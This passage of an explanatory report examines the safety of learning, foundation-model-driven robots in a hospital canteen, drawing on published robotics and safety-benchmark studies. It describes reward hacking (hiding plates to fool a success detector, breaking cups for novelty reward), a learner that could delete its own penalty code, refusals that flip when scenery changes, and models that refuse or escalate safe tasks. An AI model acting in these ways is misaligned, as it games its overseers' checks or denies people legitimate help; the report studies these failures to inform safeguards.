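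Both methods usually need somebody to put things back between attempts. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided most of that work by using the end of one task as the start of the next. Once the robot has put a cube in a bowl, for example, it can practise taking the cube out. A vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible given the current state of the table. The software chooses among them at random, weighting each by its recent failure rate, so a task that succeeds 40% of the time comes up six times as often as one that succeeds 90% of the time. This is efficient, but the robot mostly practises what it does worst, which in a canteen could be carrying soup.

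The model then compares pictures from before and after the attempt to determine whether it succeeded. This comparison can miss what happened in between, such as the robot knocking a glass into someone's lap and then setting it upright again.

It also gives the robot a way to earn its reward without doing the job. If success means that the camera sees no crockery on the table, the robot can carry the plates to the hatch, cover them with a napkin or push them onto a chair. The last two are quicker, so a robot that happens to try either will learn to prefer it. The best of the five models that Fang and colleagues tested made no mistakes on 100 pairs of pictures. That is reassuring for ordinary attempts, but a model with a 1% error rate would do as well more than a third of the time. A learning robot also keeps producing new pictures, and it is rewarded whenever the model mistakes a failure for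 a success.

In open-ended learning, one common novelty signal gives a robot a reward of 1/√n for reaching a situation for the nth time, which is 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. A robot that keeps putting a cup on a shelf soon gets almost no reward for it. But breaking a cup leaves a different pattern of pieces each time, so if the software counts each pattern as a new situation, the robot can get the full reward for every cup it breaks.

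Rewarding improvement in competence avoids this particular problem, because the robot doesn't get much better at breaking cups, but it can lead the robot to master other unwanted skills. If the robot's success at opening the ward door rises from 20% to 60%, the improvement earns a reward, and the robot keeps practising. It moves on to something else at 95%, when there is little left to gain and it has already learned to open the door.

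### How often a rare action happens

Suppose each of the 20 canteen robots makes 500 trials a day while clearing tables and practicing between meals. This pace is realistic, since the single arm that Fang and colleagues used made 456 attempts in six hours.

20 robots × 500 trials × 365 days = 3,650,000 trials a year

If one trial in a million includes a harmful action, the hospital should expect an average of 3.65 such trials a year. The chance of a year without any is less than 3%.

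Even large experiments are too small to reveal such a rate. In *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), robots chose their own tasks in four office buildings and produced about 77,000 trials in seven months. The canteen fleet would run as many trials in eight days.

The sum also assumes a constant rate, which learning makes unlikely. A robot that gets better at carrying bowls will drop fewer of them, while one that has discovered how well leaning works will lean far more often. Because the robots share a policy, such a change can reach all 20 at once, so harmful actions may cluster in a single lunch instead of being spread over the year.

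### Why a limit on the average permits disasters

Designers can put harm into the learning problem explicitly. In constrained reinforcement learning, the robot receives a cost as well as a reward at each step, and the software looks for a policy that solves:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost, and γ is a factor, usually just below 1, that makes later steps count for less. E is the average over many attempts, and d is the highest average cost the designer allows. A common way to solve the problem is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. The software raises the weight when the average cost is above d and lowers it when the average is below.

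Because E is an average, the limit can allow rare but severe harm. Suppose a designer scores a light bump as 1 and a scald as 1,000, and permits an average of 0.01 per trial. Ignoring γ, a robot that bumps someone in one trial out of 100 meets the limit exactly, as does a robot that never bumps anyone but scalds someone in one trial out of 100,000 (1,000 / 100,000 = 0.01). At 10,000 trials a day, a fleet of the second kind of robot would scald someone about every ten days without exceeding the limit.

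A better constraint would limit the average cost of the worst one in 1,000 trials. For the bumping robot, those trials are all bumps, so the average is 1. For the scalding robot, one in 100 of those trials is a scald and the rest are harmless, so the average is 10. A limit of 2 would therefore allow the bumping robot and exclude the scalding one.

This limit needs much more data. The scalding robot has a 95% chance of completing 5,000 practice trials without scalding anybody, and its measured harm would then be zero. The penalty for harm also rises only after harm has occurred, so a robot that practises among people learns to avoid harm partly by causing it. Constrained learning is therefore useful for frequent, mild effects such as scuffed chairs and spilled water, but it is a poor defence against rare, serious ones such as scalds.

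### Shields, recovery and practice in simulation

When a robot could cause severe harm, its limits must work before the first accident. An action shield is a safety filter that runs while the robot is learning, so the robot tries only commands that pass the filter. A shield on the canteen robot could block any command that would tilt a full cup or move the gripper over an occupied seat. It can block only what its designer described and its sensors detect, so a shield designed only for cups would not prevent accidents with chairs.

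The designer also has to decide what the robot learns from a blocked command. Suppose the policy selects a fast swing, the shield substitutes a slow one, and the delivery succeeds. If the software credits the fast swing with the success, the policy will select it more often. Crediting the slow swing, which the motors performed, avoids that mistake. A small penalty for each blocked command also helps keep the policy away from the boundary.

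Even so, the policy may come to rely on the shield. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with controllers that help a robot while it collects experience. They say engineers have to remove this help to find out which abilities the policy has absorbed. Engineers should test a canteen robot without its shield in simulation or behind a barrier, and leave the shield on wherever there are people.

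Another approach restricts how far learning can change the robot. Fang and colleagues froze the original model and let the robot learn only a correction of limited size. The software applied the correction only when it predicted that doing so would make success sufficiently more likely. The size limit helps with safety because it keeps each command close to the original model's. The prediction test helps much less, because it would accept a correction that makes both success and a spill more likely.

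A recovery policy takes over when the robot is close to trouble and returns it to a state from which it can continue. If a tray begins to slide, for example, the robot might stop and lower it onto the nearest free surface. The designer sets the estimated risk at which the policy takes over. A low threshold interrupts a lot of useful practice, while a high one may leave too little time to save the tray.

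Fang and colleagues doubt that a robot can learn to restore any scene, since that may require most of the skill it is meant to be learning. Their results support this. People had to step in 30 times during the six-hour run, 21 of them because an object had fallen into an awkward position, seven because objects were hard to separate, and two because something was out of reach. The robot was working at a table on eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. Spilling soup cannot be reversed, so a recovery policy in the canteen has to act before the bowl tips.

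Practice in simulation keeps people out of the way while the robot is making its worst mistakes. Han and colleagues describe several systems that learn in simulation first and then continue on a real robot, but warn that a policy may exploit the simulator's errors and that realistic-looking video doesn't prove the experience is useful. If simulated chairs never tip over, the robot isn't penalized for leaning on them, and more simulated practice would only strengthen the habit it brings to the canteen.

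### Written rules and bounded places

Ahn and colleagues combined several of these limits in a setting much like the canteen. Their robots, each with one arm on a wheeled base, worked in offices, kitchens and cafeterias where people were moving about. A robot drove to a spot with some objects, and a vision-language model described the scene. A language model proposed tasks, and a language model then either matched each proposal with a way to carry it out or rejected it.

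Both steps included a list of written rules, which the team called a robot constitution. The first rule was that a robot may not injure a human being. Others excluded tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects, electrical objects, or anything heavier than a book, and tasks that needed two arms.

In 64 scenes, the language model proposed 259 tasks, of which people judged 31 to be unsafe or impossible. The second step rejected 17 of the 31 and accepted the other 14. The system had proposed all 14 for a human to perform by remote control, and the operators refused them. About 6.5% of the accepted tasks were still unsuitable. If the canteen fleet chose its 10,000 daily trials this way, about 650 would be unsuitable, though many of those would be impossible rather than unsafe.

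The team also set up five difficult scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Without the rules, only 18% of the proposals were both safe and feasible. Adding the rules to the first step raised the share to 70%. With the rules in both steps, 83% of the tasks that passed were safe and feasible. Written rules clearly help and are easy to add, but five of the 30 tasks that passed were still unsuitable, and Ahn and colleagues conclude that some human supervision remains necessary.

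A stated purpose had a similar effect. When the prompt included one, such as collecting gardening tasks, 61% of the proposals were relevant to it, compared with 28% without it. The purpose steered the robot's choices without fully restricting them. A fixed list of tasks is stricter. The robot that Fang and colleagues used could choose only among its eight tasks.

The purpose "clear the tables" gives the canteen robot no reason to practise on the ward door, but it doesn't rule out moving chairs, because that helps to clear tables.

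The strongest limits in the AutoRT study worked without a language model. Each robot had to stay in a fixed area and paused if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold. The team removed dangerous objects beforehand. Unless a barrier surrounded the workspace, at least one person had to keep every robot in view, and anyone could stop a robot with a physical button. One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. At the ratio for mobile robots, the canteen would need four to seven supervisors for its 20 robots, which might be more people than it now employs to clear tables.

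AutoRT is weaker evidence about robots that change their own behaviour, because its robots chose their tasks but didn't learn while doing them. A hand-written picking program carried out about 95% of the trials and succeeded in 21% of them. A learned model made only 936 attempts and succeeded in 4.7%. The researchers later trained a different model on the data, and its successes at picking up objects from different heights rose from none in 24 attempts to three.

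### Robots that improve while they work

By 2026, robots were updating their own policies during operation. Three studies from that year differ mainly in what they still required of people.

| Study | Robots and tasks | What people did during learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 two-armed robots, eight tasks, about 60 robot-hours | Took over when they judged it necessary | Average score of 95% across all tasks |
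| Fang and colleagues | One arm, eight tabletop tasks, 456 attempts in a typical six-hour run | Rearranged the scene 30 times in that run, but gave no success labels | Success rose from 55% to 71.9%, averaged over five runs |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Up to 96 robots, five tasks | Labelled each attempt and reset the scene, but corrected no movements | Success of 93.3% to 99.2%, with 120 trials per task |

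These robots needed less correction over time, but none of them learned alone. The single arm ran for at most 48 minutes without help. The 96 robots had already learned from human demonstrations and corrections before the experiment began. During the experiment, a robot in the fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average, typically a lost network connection, a low battery or a joint at its limit. These faults took up only 1.3% of robot time, and most were harmless interruptions to packing or assembly. A lost connection would be more serious if the robot were carrying hot soup past a diner.

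The results also measure success, which is different from safety. *Learning from Fleet Experience* defines a policy's reliability as its probability of completing the task. On its phone-packaging task, learning raised that probability from 79.2% to 98.3%. But this measure doesn't distinguish a failed attempt that leaves a phone on the table from one that throws it across the room, or a clean success from one that bends the box.

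Wang and colleagues' tasks included slicing fruit and brewing tea with hot water, which are close to the canteen's worst hazards. Their robots averaged 91% on the long tasks, compared with 68% for a policy trained only on human demonstrations. An operator could take over at any time, and the software also learned from the operator's movements. The scores are good evidence that supervised practice works, but not of what the same robots would have done with the knife unsupervised.

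### Review before a robot keeps or shares a skill

The simplest way to limit a robot's learning is to make it forget what it has learned. Han and colleagues distinguish changes that a robot discards when a task ends from changes that it keeps for later tasks. A canteen robot could adjust its grip to a greasy plate and then return to its original settings. This would erase bad habits but also good ones, so the robot would have to relearn how to grip greasy plates every lunchtime.

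If a robot keeps what it learns, someone has to decide when a change becomes permanent. Wang and colleagues sent an updated policy to all 16 robots every 50 training steps, far too often for a person to test each version. RECAP, a training method from 2025, collects experience and retrains in separate rounds, so engineers can check the result between rounds. Wang and colleagues object that working in rounds is slow and delays the use of new experience.

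The delay seems worth it for the canteen. The robots could collect experience all week and receive a tested update on Sunday. If one robot learned on Monday to lean on chairs, the habit wouldn't reach the other 19 before the check. A useful discovery, such as a better grip for the hospital's new cups, would also have to wait until Sunday.

Han and colleagues describe one system, RegenHarness, that keeps proposed changes, verified progress and released versions separate. Before release, it runs regression checks to test whether a change has broken something that used to work. It can return to an earlier version if needed. A record of versions also helps establish liability for a product that keeps learning.

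Reviewers should check both a skill and the conditions attached to it. Han and colleagues point out that a stored skill is safe to reuse only if the conditions under which it worked are stored with it. A quick turn that the robot learned with empty cups may be good, but the skill library has to record that the cups were empty.

Some newer systems can revise how they learn, including their rewards, their choice of practice tasks and their training code. A robot that can edit the program that penalizes it for touching chairs can improve its score by deleting the penalty. The cost limits, shields and release tests therefore belong in software that the learning process cannot change. Han and colleagues similarly keep the final tests outside the learning loop, so that the test results don't influence the changes being tested.

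### Fixed limits or limits that widen

A designer can fix the bounds on learning before the robot starts work, or begin with narrow bounds and widen them as evidence accumulates. Fang and colleagues used a fixed list of tasks for practical reasons. The list kept the robot to instructions that its original model could plausibly carry out, and made clear how one task could lead to another. Safety is an even stronger reason for such a list, because a robot that never practises with hot liquids can't scald anyone while practising.

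Such limits can make a robot much less useful. Under the AutoRT rules, a canteen robot couldn't hand a tray to a patient, pick up a steak knife or lift anything heavier than a book. It would be safe, but staff would still have to do much of the clearing. Fang and colleagues regard their list as a limitation and hope to let future robots discover new things to practise.

Van Lier and colleagues favour widening the bounds in stages. They argue that some trial and error is unavoidable because people can't know in advance exactly how a robot will be useful. They would start in an organisation such as a hospital, where it is clear who is affected and several people can oversee the robot. The organisation could then extend the robot's area step by step and phase out unwanted habits. Later, in private homes, an authorised envelope of behaviours would govern what robots may learn.

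This makes better use of the robot, but patients and staff bear the risk of the experiment. The evidence also applies to fewer situations than it seems to. The fleet could complete 100,000 safe trials with empty cups in ten days, but researchers would learn very little from them about carrying soup. Each time the policy changes, some of the earlier evidence no longer reflects how the robot behaves.

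Van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability doesn't make catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, but that a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if people can contain it and easily repair the effects. On that basis, the hospital could let the robots experiment with stacking plates and with routes between empty tables and, after a few months without trouble, let them try moving unoccupied chairs. The robots would still not be allowed to practise with knives or hot drinks, or to reach over seated diners, however good their record looked, so staff would have to keep carrying the coffee.

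## Judging whether an instruction is safe to carry out

Semantic safety means avoiding actions that are physically possible but harmful because of what they mean in context. For example, whether a canteen robot should bring someone a coffee depends on who is asking, who is sitting at the table and whether the cup has a lid. Force and speed limits don't cover these factors. A robot can stay within those limits and still hand hot coffee to a child or put a bottle of bleach beside the salad.

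Vision-language models now control some robots. They can interpret a scene and talk to people, but they also make things up, and users can sometimes persuade them to break their rules. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton University therefore introduced the ASIMOV safety tests in *Generating Robot Constitutions* (2025).

### How a foundation model runs a robot

Many recent robots divide the work between two models. A planner reads the instruction, looks at camera images and chooses the next step, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns that step into motor commands. Google DeepMind released both kinds in July 2026 as part of its Gemini Robotics 2 family. The planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning"). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers declare the VLA and the navigation software as tools the planner can call.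 The planner can also call Google Search or any other function the developer has defined.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the loop such a planner works in. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. At each turn, it gathers the standing instructions and new sensor data, the model outputs one tool call, and the harness executes the call and records the result. The task ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Coding agents, which write and run software, work in the same loop. This harness allows the robot only one call per turn because the results of physical actions are hard to predict. A robot can't undo a spill the way a coding agent can usually undo a bad edit.

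The planner is also slow compared with the robot's movements. In *VoLo* (2026), the planner checked on a moving robot once every five seconds, and the system held the robot still if the planner needed more time. A canteen robot at full speed would travel 5 m between checks. The planner can therefore decide whether the robot should carry the coffee, but the robot has to rely on its physical limits to stop for a child who runs across the aisle.

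### A coffee for table six

Suppose a member of staff tells a robot to take a coffee to table six. The camera shows a steaming cup without a lid at the hatch. At table six, a girl of about four sits next to an empty chair with a coat over it. To judge whether the instruction is safe, the planner has to detect that the drink is hot, that the person at the table is a child, and that the adult is away from the table.

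The planner then proposes three tool calls: pick up the cup, drive to table six, and hand the cup to the person there. This plan follows the instruction exactly, and every movement stays within the robot's limits on speed, force and distance.

Before the robot moves, a guard checks the plan against the scene and finds that the last step would put a hot drink in a child's hands. The guard sends the plan back with three conditions: the cup must have a lid, it must stay out of the child's reach, and only an adult may take it. Refusing the order would be a mistake, since the coffee is presumably for whoever left a coat there.

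The robot waits for someone at the hatch to put a lid on the cup, then drives to the table. There it has to check again, because the guard approved a plan based on a picture that may be half a minute old. If the adult has come back, the robot hands over the coffee. Otherwise it returns the cup to the hatch and tells the staff.

Any of these stages can fail while the others work. The camera might miss a small child behind the table, or the planner might recognise both the child and the hot cup but not infer that the cup could burn the child. The second error is common. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a literature survey, describes a benchmark called AgentSafe on which many agents perceived the hazards but failed to plan around them.

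### Ways to check a plan

The simplest check is a robot constitution like AutoRT's, a set of written rules that the planner receives with each instruction. The hospital's safety officer can read and change it in minutes. But the model has to interpret the rules each time, and "no hot drinks for children" leaves unclear whether a fifteen-year-old may have lukewarm cocoa.

Developers can also train the model on safety constraints. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, gave a Gemini model pictures and a physical rule, such as a maximum weight it could lift. They trained it to list every object in the picture and mark each as allowed or forbidden before answering. A second round of training penalised it for choosing a forbidden object. After only 200 examples, the model broke the rules less often than any of the large commercial models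 they tested, and its written reasoning was half as long.

A separate guard reviews each plan or tool call before the robot executes it. It can be another language model, which can weigh unfamiliar situations but can also misjudge them, or it can be ordinary code that enforces formal task rules. A rule for the canteen might be:

always (robot releases hot drink → lid is on AND receiver is an adult)

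The guard tracks whether each condition is true and blocks any call that would break the rule. Given the same inputs, it always makes the same decision, and an engineer can test it exhaustively. It still depends on other software to recognise a hot drink and an adult. If that software mistakes two children in every hundred for adults, the guard will allow the robot to give those two children coffee.

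### Recognising a danger

Current models can identify many of the ways people get hurt, but they are worse at judging what to do about it. Jindal and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both abilities with ASIMOV-2.0, which they built from emergency-department reports collected at about 100 US hospitals in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the reports into short scenarios, other models generated pictures and videos, and human raters supplied the correct answers. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, rate its severity, and judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk.

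| Part of the test | Sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | 319 | The largest models from three companies named the likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average, but the best score for judging an action's effect was 74% |
| Videos of accidents and harmless scenes | 287 | Accuracy on risks was lower than for text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the last chance to intervene in 56% of videos |
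| Pictures with a rule about the robot's limits | 164 | Models chose a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The tests involved no robots, and newer models have replaced all those tested. The score for judging actions is also hard to interpret, because only 41 of the 319 proposed actions made an injury more likely. A model that missed all 41 could still score 87% by judging the rest correctly. A hospital would care far more about how a model judges those 41 actions than about its overall score.

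### Google DeepMind's tests of its own planner

Google DeepMind also tested Gemini Robotics ER 2. Hansen and Xu chart the safety results, and *Gemini Robotics 2*, a post on a software vendor's blog (Utomo, 2026), gives the figures. ER 2 scored 97.9% on following safety instructions, compared with 47.2% for its predecessor, ER 1.6. On recognising people within a metre, it scored 93.0%, up from 51.1%. The general-purpose models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came close to ER 2 on instructions but scored only 77.1% and 83.4% on recognising people.

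A score of 93% is a large improvement, but far below what performance level d requires of a safety function. If people came within a metre of a canteen robot 100 times an hour during lunch, and the score carried over, ER 2 would misjudge about seven of those encounters. Some of these errors would be needless stops, but the planner can't replace a laser scanner.

Hansen and Xu also tested how precisely ER 2 can find the moment when a critical event happens in a video. Their example is knowing when to stop pouring coffee. ER 2's average error was 0.96 seconds. If a jug pours 50 ml a second, that is 48 ml too much or too little, and the extra coffee could make a nearly full cup overflow.

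ASIMOV-Agentic is the test closest to the coffee order. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google DeepMind published the scores in a separate safety report, not in its launch posts. Parada calls ER 2 the company's safest robotics model so far, but only in following constraints and detecting people.

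Google DeepMind's terms of use are more cautious than its announcements. The model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits users from using the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A hospital whose robot had just served a meal to a patient fasting before surgery would have a weak defence in arguing that clearing tables isn't healthcare. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the earlier version 1.5, similarly warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

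A successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, is already out. kv.by's Russian-language news report *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* quotes Google as claiming a 43% rise in the share of tasks completed safely near people.

### Acting, asking or calling a person

A guard that could only approve or reject plans would have to either deny table six its coffee or let the girl have the coffee. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six responses.

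| Response | When it is appropriate | Canteen example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is safe as it stands | Take an empty tray to the hatch |
| Refuse | The goal itself is harmful | Pour soup over a diner |
| Clarify | Necessary information is missing | A patient asks for "my tablets" and there are two cups of them |
| Constrain | The goal is fine but needs safeguards | Take a coffee to table six |
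| Recover | Something went wrong, but the robot can put it right | An empty paper cup has fallen off the tray |
| Escalate | The situation needs a person | A glass has shattered over the salad |

The test by Cui and colleagues has 1,632 tasks: 1,092 show a single picture, and 540 show a sequence of two to eight frames in which the situation develops. They used generated videos because staging real accidents would be dangerous, so the test involved no robots. Five experts reviewed the answers. When three others relabelled a sample without seeing those answers, their majority verdict matched the official answer for 94.0% of the single pictures and 91.7% of the sequences, so even careful people would not score 100%.

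To pass, a model has to choose the right response, identify the danger and propose a workable next step. In the coffee example, it would have to choose "constrain", identify the hot cup as a danger to the child, and suggest a safeguard such as a lid. The marking is lenient on safeguards, because a model needs to name only half of those in the reference answer. GPT-5 marked the answers, and in a check it passed about 5% of those that human markers had failed.

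The results for sequences show two opposite kinds of error:

| Model | Fully correct | Went ahead when it should have intervened | Held back when it could have gone ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.9% | 22.1% | 22.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 9.6% | 88.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.1% | 23.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 27.4% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

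RoboBrain, which was built specifically for robots, went ahead with almost everything. The best general-purpose models seldom went ahead when there was danger, but they restricted many safe tasks. Most scenes in the test contain a hazard, so these models would probably hold back less often on ordinary lunch orders. Even so, a robot that questioned one safe order in four would delay the kitchen at lunchtime.

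Conditional orders like the coffee request were difficult at every stage. In sequences that called for safeguards, GPT-6 Astra chose the right response 70.4% of the time. It identified the danger in 93.9% of those cases. Where it identified the danger, it proposed an adequate way to handle it 72.9% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of 48%. Many of the failures came after the model had identified the danger, when it had to work out what to do.

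Cui and colleagues also removed the pictures and gave the models only the written task. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on single pictures fell from 50.3% to 32.3%. It still got nearly a third of the answers right without the pictures, which suggests that some of the instructions give the answer away, whereas a real order for coffee would not mention the child.

### Refusals that change with the scene

A robot also has to keep refusing an unsafe instruction when something irrelevant changes. Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Refusals That Bend*, gave Gemini Robotics ER 2 a written constitution and 1,121 instructions from a dataset whose makers had labelled every instruction unsafe. The model refused 846 of them, or about 75%. The researchers then edited one ordinary object into the picture, without changing the instruction or making the task safe, and repeated the test with different objects.

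In 20.2% of the 846 tasks, at least one added object led the planner to accept a request it had refused. Averaged over all tasks and objects, this happened 5.68% of the time, compared with 0.24% when the researchers repeated the request with the original picture. The reversals were therefore a response to the changed scene, not random variation. The experiment measured how often the planner changed its decision, but it used edited images and no robot, so it did not measure how often anyone would have been hurt.

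Refusals were most stable when the instruction or the picture made the hazard obvious, and least stable when the hazard arose only from the combination of the two. The coffee order is a combined hazard, since neither a coffee nor a four-year-old is alarming alone. People also rearrange canteen tables all day without bad intent, so a designer learns little from testing a refusal in one tidy scene and should repeat the test with bags, trays and flowers on the table. Lin and colleagues recommend checking each task this way before deployment.

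### Real arms near real people

Few tests of semantic safety use physical robots. *LEASH* (2026) reports one in which general-purpose models controlled robot arms through a harness, much as a coding agent controls a computer. In one task the arm had to move a cleaver around a person's hand, and in another it had to pass someone a small knife. None of the four models tested (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) completed either task safely in any trial.

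In many of the trials, the arm never started the required movement. In two trials with the cleaver, with the paper's own safety gates in place, the arm lifted and the model then declined to continue. The two GPT models had rarely declined such tasks in simulation, a difference the paper calls the "Human-Presence Gap". The gap may reflect caution about people, or the models may have had more trouble with a physical arm. Either way, the simulation was a poor predictor of the physical trials. Declining before the arm moves avoids the risk of cutting someone, but stopping partway can leave a person to take the cleaver from the gripper.

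Other robots acted too readily. Robocurve, an outside research group, gave robots dangerous instructions, and the robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian news report *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. The figure rose to 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. These figures are second-hand and warrant some caution, but they matter for kitchen robots because steam and grease can blur a lens even without an attack.

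### Which harms count

All these tests depend on someone having already decided which actions are harmful. A rule that a robot may not injure people doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Forbidding every action that might injure someone would stop the robot from serving hot drinks, since any of them could scald, while forbidding only actions certain to injure someone would let it hand hot coffee to a child. The designer has to choose a level of risk between these extremes, based on what the action is good for and who bears the risk. Hospitals already make this choice when they let human staff carry soup past patients.

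The definition of harm is also unclear. On a common philosophical account, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This explains why taking a steak knife away from a confused patient may not harm him, even if he objects. But suppose a robot gives a girl hot coffee and she scalds herself with it. If she would otherwise have grabbed a hot coffee from the next table and scalded herself just as badly, then on this account the robot hasn't harmed her. Most people would find that absurd. A designer can avoid the problem by prohibiting the action itself, so that the robot doesn't have to calculate what would have happened otherwise.

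In other cases, a person's choice may conflict with their welfare. A diabetic visitor who orders cake is entitled to eat it, and a robot that refused to serve it would be meddling. A patient who must not eat before an operation is different, because the meal could be dangerous under anaesthesia. The robot could tell the two apart by checking medical records, but giving 20 canteen robots access to everyone's records would harm patients' privacy. The hospital could instead give fasting patients a coloured wristband, which the robot could check without knowing anything else about them.

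The hardest question is how far a robot must go to prevent harm that it didn't cause. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second requirement is far more demanding, because a canteen robot that followed it literally would have to stop clearing tables and watch everyone who was using a knife.

Many philosophers hold that the duty not to cause harm is stricter than the duty to prevent it, partly because a duty to prevent all harm would leave people no freedom to do anything else. Others reply that a scald hurts just as much whether a robot caused it or failed to prevent it, and that a robot that could easily move a hot drink away from a toddler should do so. This reply is convincing when the robot only has to move the cup, but less so when it would have to grab the toddler, which could also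 injure her. The argument about freedom has less force for robots than for people, because robots don't get tired or lose their freedom, though staff and diners would still have to put up with the interruptions.

Safety tests have an answer to this question built in, with no argument for it. In the videos for ASIMOV-2.0, the correct answer is the last moment a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury, which assumes that the robot should step in. A more limited duty seems right for the canteen. The robot should not cause harm by its own actions, and if it notices a danger it should stop, warn people and call the staff, but not take hold of anyone. The hospital should state this duty explicitly, because otherwise the robot's duty will depend on how the planner interprets the word "harm".

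Refusing isn't automatically harmless either. A patient with weak hands may go thirsty if the robot won't bring her a glass of water.

### A separate guard or a safer model

Kim and colleagues' argument for keeping physical safety filters separate from the foundation model also applies to semantic checks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that better reasoning doesn't determine what a tool is permitted to do. A planner that reasons well about making coffee may still have access to a tool that opens the cupboard where the bleach is kept. A guard can block that tool whatever the planner outputs, and engineers can test the guard once and keep it when they replace the planner. Any update to a trained model may change its safety behaviour, so engineers have to retest the model after each one.

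A guard adds more protection when its mistakes differ from the planner's. Suppose the planner goes ahead in 3.4% of dangerous cases, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on sequences, and the guard also misses 3.4%. If their errors are independent, both will miss only about 0.12% of dangerous cases. If the guard is a copy of the same model given the same image, it may miss nearly all the cases the planner misses, which would keep the combined rate close to 3.4%.

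Adding a guard also increases needless refusals. If the planner and an independent guard each refuse 10% of safe orders, the robot will refuse 19% of them. Adding more guards of the same kind would therefore make the robot much less useful and possibly not much safer. A guard with its own source of information is better. A temperature sensor in the gripper can detect a hot cup without any analysis of the scene, and a tag on each bottle of bleach can identify it even when the label is turned away.

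The main argument for training is that a guard can only veto or restrict what the planner proposes. If the planner never proposes using a lid, a guard that rejects its plans will leave the coffee at the hatch. It is also impossible to write a rule for every combination of object, person and place, whereas a trained model can sometimes handle a combination it has never seen. Jindal and colleagues show that training with only 200 examples can improve judgement.

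Training a model to avoid danger can also make it ask for help it doesn't need. After Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 40,000 examples, it stopped going ahead in dangerous sequences altogether. But it also called for a person in 55.6% of the cases where it could have fixed the problem itself, up from 7.1%. In a canteen, such a robot would call someone over to pick up most of the paper cups it dropped. The training made the model more cautious but didn't teach it very well when caution was necessary.

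Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* advises developers to combine the vision-language-action (VLA) model with a reasoning model for semantic safety and with separate low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. The company compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. The advice is sensible, but the reasoning model is itself a foundation model, so semantic safety would still depend on a trained model's judgement.

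In the canteen, the safety checks are best divided by severity. Simple code with its own sensors should guard against the few harms that are serious and easy to describe, such as those from hot liquids, knives, bleach and other people's medicines. The trained planner can handle the many milder cases and prompt a person when its confidence is low. For example, the code would prevent any hot drink from leaving the hatch without a lid, and the planner would work out whose coat was on a chair.

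## Stopping safely and human supervision

When a robot meets a fault or a question it can't settle, it normally stops, and it may call a person. Either response can be unsafe. A sudden stop can spill soup or trap a hand, and the person may be too slow, too busy or no longer paying attention.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop.

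| Category | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once, and brakes or friction stop the machine | Nothing controls the movement on the way to a standstill |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine under control, then lose power | The drives and their controller have to keep working until it stops |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine under control and keep their power | A later fault can set the machine moving again |

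An emergency stop, such as the red button on a machine, must be category 0 or 1, so that the motors end up without power. Category 2 suits short pauses, such as when a diner walks past, because the robot can resume quickly. However, a separate safety function must check that the robot is standing still and cut the power if it moves.

The advantage of a Category 0 stop is that it relies on very few working parts. It stops an arm even when the control software has crashed, provided the arm has spring-loaded brakes that close when the power is cut. Without brakes, a wheeled base would coast and a raised arm would drop.

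A controlled stop lets the designer choose how hard the robot brakes. If the canteen robot is carrying soup and brakes from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 s, the surface of the soup tilts by about 19°. In a bowl 16 cm across, the soup rises about 2.7 cm at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. Braking over a full second reduces the rise to 0.8 cm, but the robot then travels 0.50 m instead of 0.15 m. The gentle stop is better when the battery is low, but the hard stop is better when a child is in the way. Putting a lid on the bowl makes the choice much easier because the robot can then brake hard with less risk of spilling.

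### Choosing a safe state

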